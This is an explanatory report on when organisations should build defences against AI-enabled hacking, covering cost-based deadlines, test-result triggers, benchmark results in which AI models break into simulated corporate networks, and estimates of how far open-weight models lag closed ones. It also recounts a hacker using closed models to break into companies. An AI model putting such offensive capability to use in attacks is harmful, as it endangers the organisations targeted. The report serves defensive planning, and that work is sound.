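How much risk to accept depends on the costs. Finishing a year later saves a year of running costs, c. If the threat has already arrived, it also adds a year of losses that the defence would have prevented, D. If F is the probability that the threat has arrived, delay pays only while F × D is less than c, so the best completion date is the one at which

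F = c / D.

With running costs of $1 million a year and preventable losses of $10 million a year, the company should aim to have the new defence in place by the end of 2027, the date by which there is a 10% chance that AI will be able to defeat its current security measures. The median date would be the right target only if the preventable losses were exactly twice the running costs.

This formula leaves out a reasonable argument for waiting. A defence built early may be designed for the wrong attack, and later tools may be cheaper and better. The argument matters most for specialised products and least for general measures such as removing unused accounts.

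### Acting on a test result

An organisation can plan around a trigger instead of a date, choosing a test result that will set off a response it has already prepared. AI developers' thresholds work this way, since reaching one commits the company to particular safeguards. A bank might decide that once a model breaks into a well-protected test network unaided, the bank will cut off suppliers' remote access, put more staff on monitoring and install urgent security updates within a day.

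Triggers have real advantages. Two directors who expect the threat in 2028 and 2035 can still agree on what to do if a particular model passes a particular test. The bank also avoids paying for expensive emergency measures years before it needs them, and it can rehearse them without the pressure of an emergency. But the plan works only if

time until the result is known + time to respond < time until attackers have the ability.

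A defence can be triggered by a test result showing that an AI model is able to defeat a security measure. This works only if getting the result and then completing the response takes less time than attackers need to get the same ability, counting from when the first model has it. A trigger suits measures that take days or weeks. A three-year project will almost never be finished in time, so its start has to depend on a forecast.

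Choosing a good test is also hard. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A planner who had chosen Zero Energy as a trigger would have seen the success rate go from zero to 100% between OpenAI's leading models of June and September, with no intermediate results.

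AISI also published the result late, on 1 December, three months after OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. OpenAI's rating would have been a much earlier trigger, but it depends on the company's judgment of its own product.

A trigger can also be set off by a questionable test result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, a step AISI had intended them to take. AISI had also switched off one of the Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. NCSC called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Unless the bank had decided in advance whether such a result counted, its directors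 would have to argue about it, which the trigger was supposed to prevent.

Saturation causes a different problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The original score may exaggerate the model's ability to exploit new flaws, perhaps because some of the older ones were in its training data. A planner who switches to the rebuilt version has to choose a new threshold, with little evidence about what any score means for real attacks.

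Tests with several levels of difficulty can give earlier warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares OpenAI's models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A bank could step up its preparations as scores rise on the Hard challenges and save the most disruptive measures until a model first solves an Elite challenge. But the difficulty labels are an imperfect guide to how hard the challenges are for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A model could therefore solve an Elite challenge while still failing many easier ones.

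### When a capability becomes downloadable

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Most attackers can't switch off a closed model's safeguards, so for many defenders the important date is when an open-weight model matches what the leading closed models can already do.

This date may be easier to forecast than the next advance. The closed model already exists and has test scores, so the forecaster only needs to estimate how long open-weight developers will take to catch up:

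open-weight date = closed model's release date + lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, found the earlier closed model with the most similar success rate, and counted the time between the two release dates as the lag. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five. The seven-month figure comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

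The range of 4 to 7 months combines different tests of two open-weight models and is not a confidence interval. Only eight of the 70 narrow tasks are at expert level. The estimate also depends on when closed models were released. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so matching GLM-5.2 with one instead of the other changes its lag by about three months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly further behind than they are. It also warns against applying the estimate to fields other than hacking.

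Later evidence broadly supports the upper part of the range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much the lag depends on the milestone. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, assessed it jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so the lag for a single success was about three months. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17. Opus 4.6, a February model, had completed 16 steps, which implies a lag of about five months. In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious level of exploit on any of the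 41 flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20. Defenders therefore have less time to protect weakly secured office networks than to prepare for new web browser exploits.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months applies to GPT-6 Astra, which reached customers in early September 2026, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. The older lag of 6 to 10 months would put the match between March and July. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, which fits either estimate. Anyone who waited for the Zero Energy result on 1 December, three months after the release, had one to four months left on the newer estimate.

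The main reason to doubt this projection is the size of the recent jumps. AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A steady lag in months also requires open-weight developers to speed up whenever the leaders do. If the leaders' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, open-weight models that are five months behind have a horizon about half as long. If it doubles every three months, their horizon is less than a third as long, so open-weight developers have to close a much larger gap in the same five months.

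The lag could also lengthen if open-weight developers lose access to closed models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, may explain why Kimi K3 trails by so much on exploits. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, they have fewer answers to copy when closed developers refuse hacking requests. Governments could interrupt the supply too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that open-weight models are more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to political decisions. But if someone stole and published a closed model's weights, the lag for that model would shrink to the time the theft took.

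Some attackers won't wait for a downloadable equivalent. Lawfare describes a report on one hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. It adds that open-weight models already help expert users work faster, though they can't run a whole campaign on request. The lag is therefore better for estimating when unrestricted use will become common than when attacks will begin.

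### What defenders can do without a date

Some measures are worth their cost even if the forecasts are wrong, because they also stop today's attackers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet.

The National Academies based much of their 2026 advice on measures of this kind. They recommended that organisations adopt stronger security practices, improve their software, build systems that can withstand a breach, and respond faster. They also advised using AI to find flaws and to summarise and share threat information. For the longer term, they proposed replacing occasional security reviews with continuous checking, repair and monitoring. Defenders could eventually gain a lasting advantage because they can see their own systems in far more detail than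 attackers can.

Incentives are likely to decide how much of this happens. In Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the news release for the consultation, co-author Nadya Bliss says the early internet showed that without incentives tied to security, security will keep receiving less attention than the release of new capabilities. A software company that saves money by shipping early, while its customers pay for the breaches, has little reason to act on a forecast.

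The National Academies also considered restricting access to the most advanced models, exports of critical hardware and the distribution of models. They expected such limits to delay the threat at best, because the technology will spread by other routes. In the example of the three-year project, though, a one-year delay would still cut the chance of being late from 45% to 27.5%, as much as starting a year earlier would. The delay would help every organisation, including those that had not begun to prepare, except any that used it to postpone the work.

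Restrictions can also hurt defenders who rely on the restricted models. When the US export directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest keeping open-weight models as one of several fallbacks. An organisation that follows the National Academies' advice to use AI in its defences should at least test whether those defences still work without its usual model.

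Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the more specific instructions NCSC gave after the Zero Energy result. Organisations should disconnect systems that don't need the internet, know who owns the rest, keep tested backups, practise recovering from an attack, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this was new but said it had become more urgent.

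The NCSC also wants organisations to find and fix flaws within hours instead of days, which may be its hardest instruction to follow. To install a repair safely that quickly, a hospital needs a copy of its systems for testing, a fast way to reverse a bad update, and staff on call at night. Putting these in place could take years, so the hospital has to start well before a test result shows that it needs repairs this fast.
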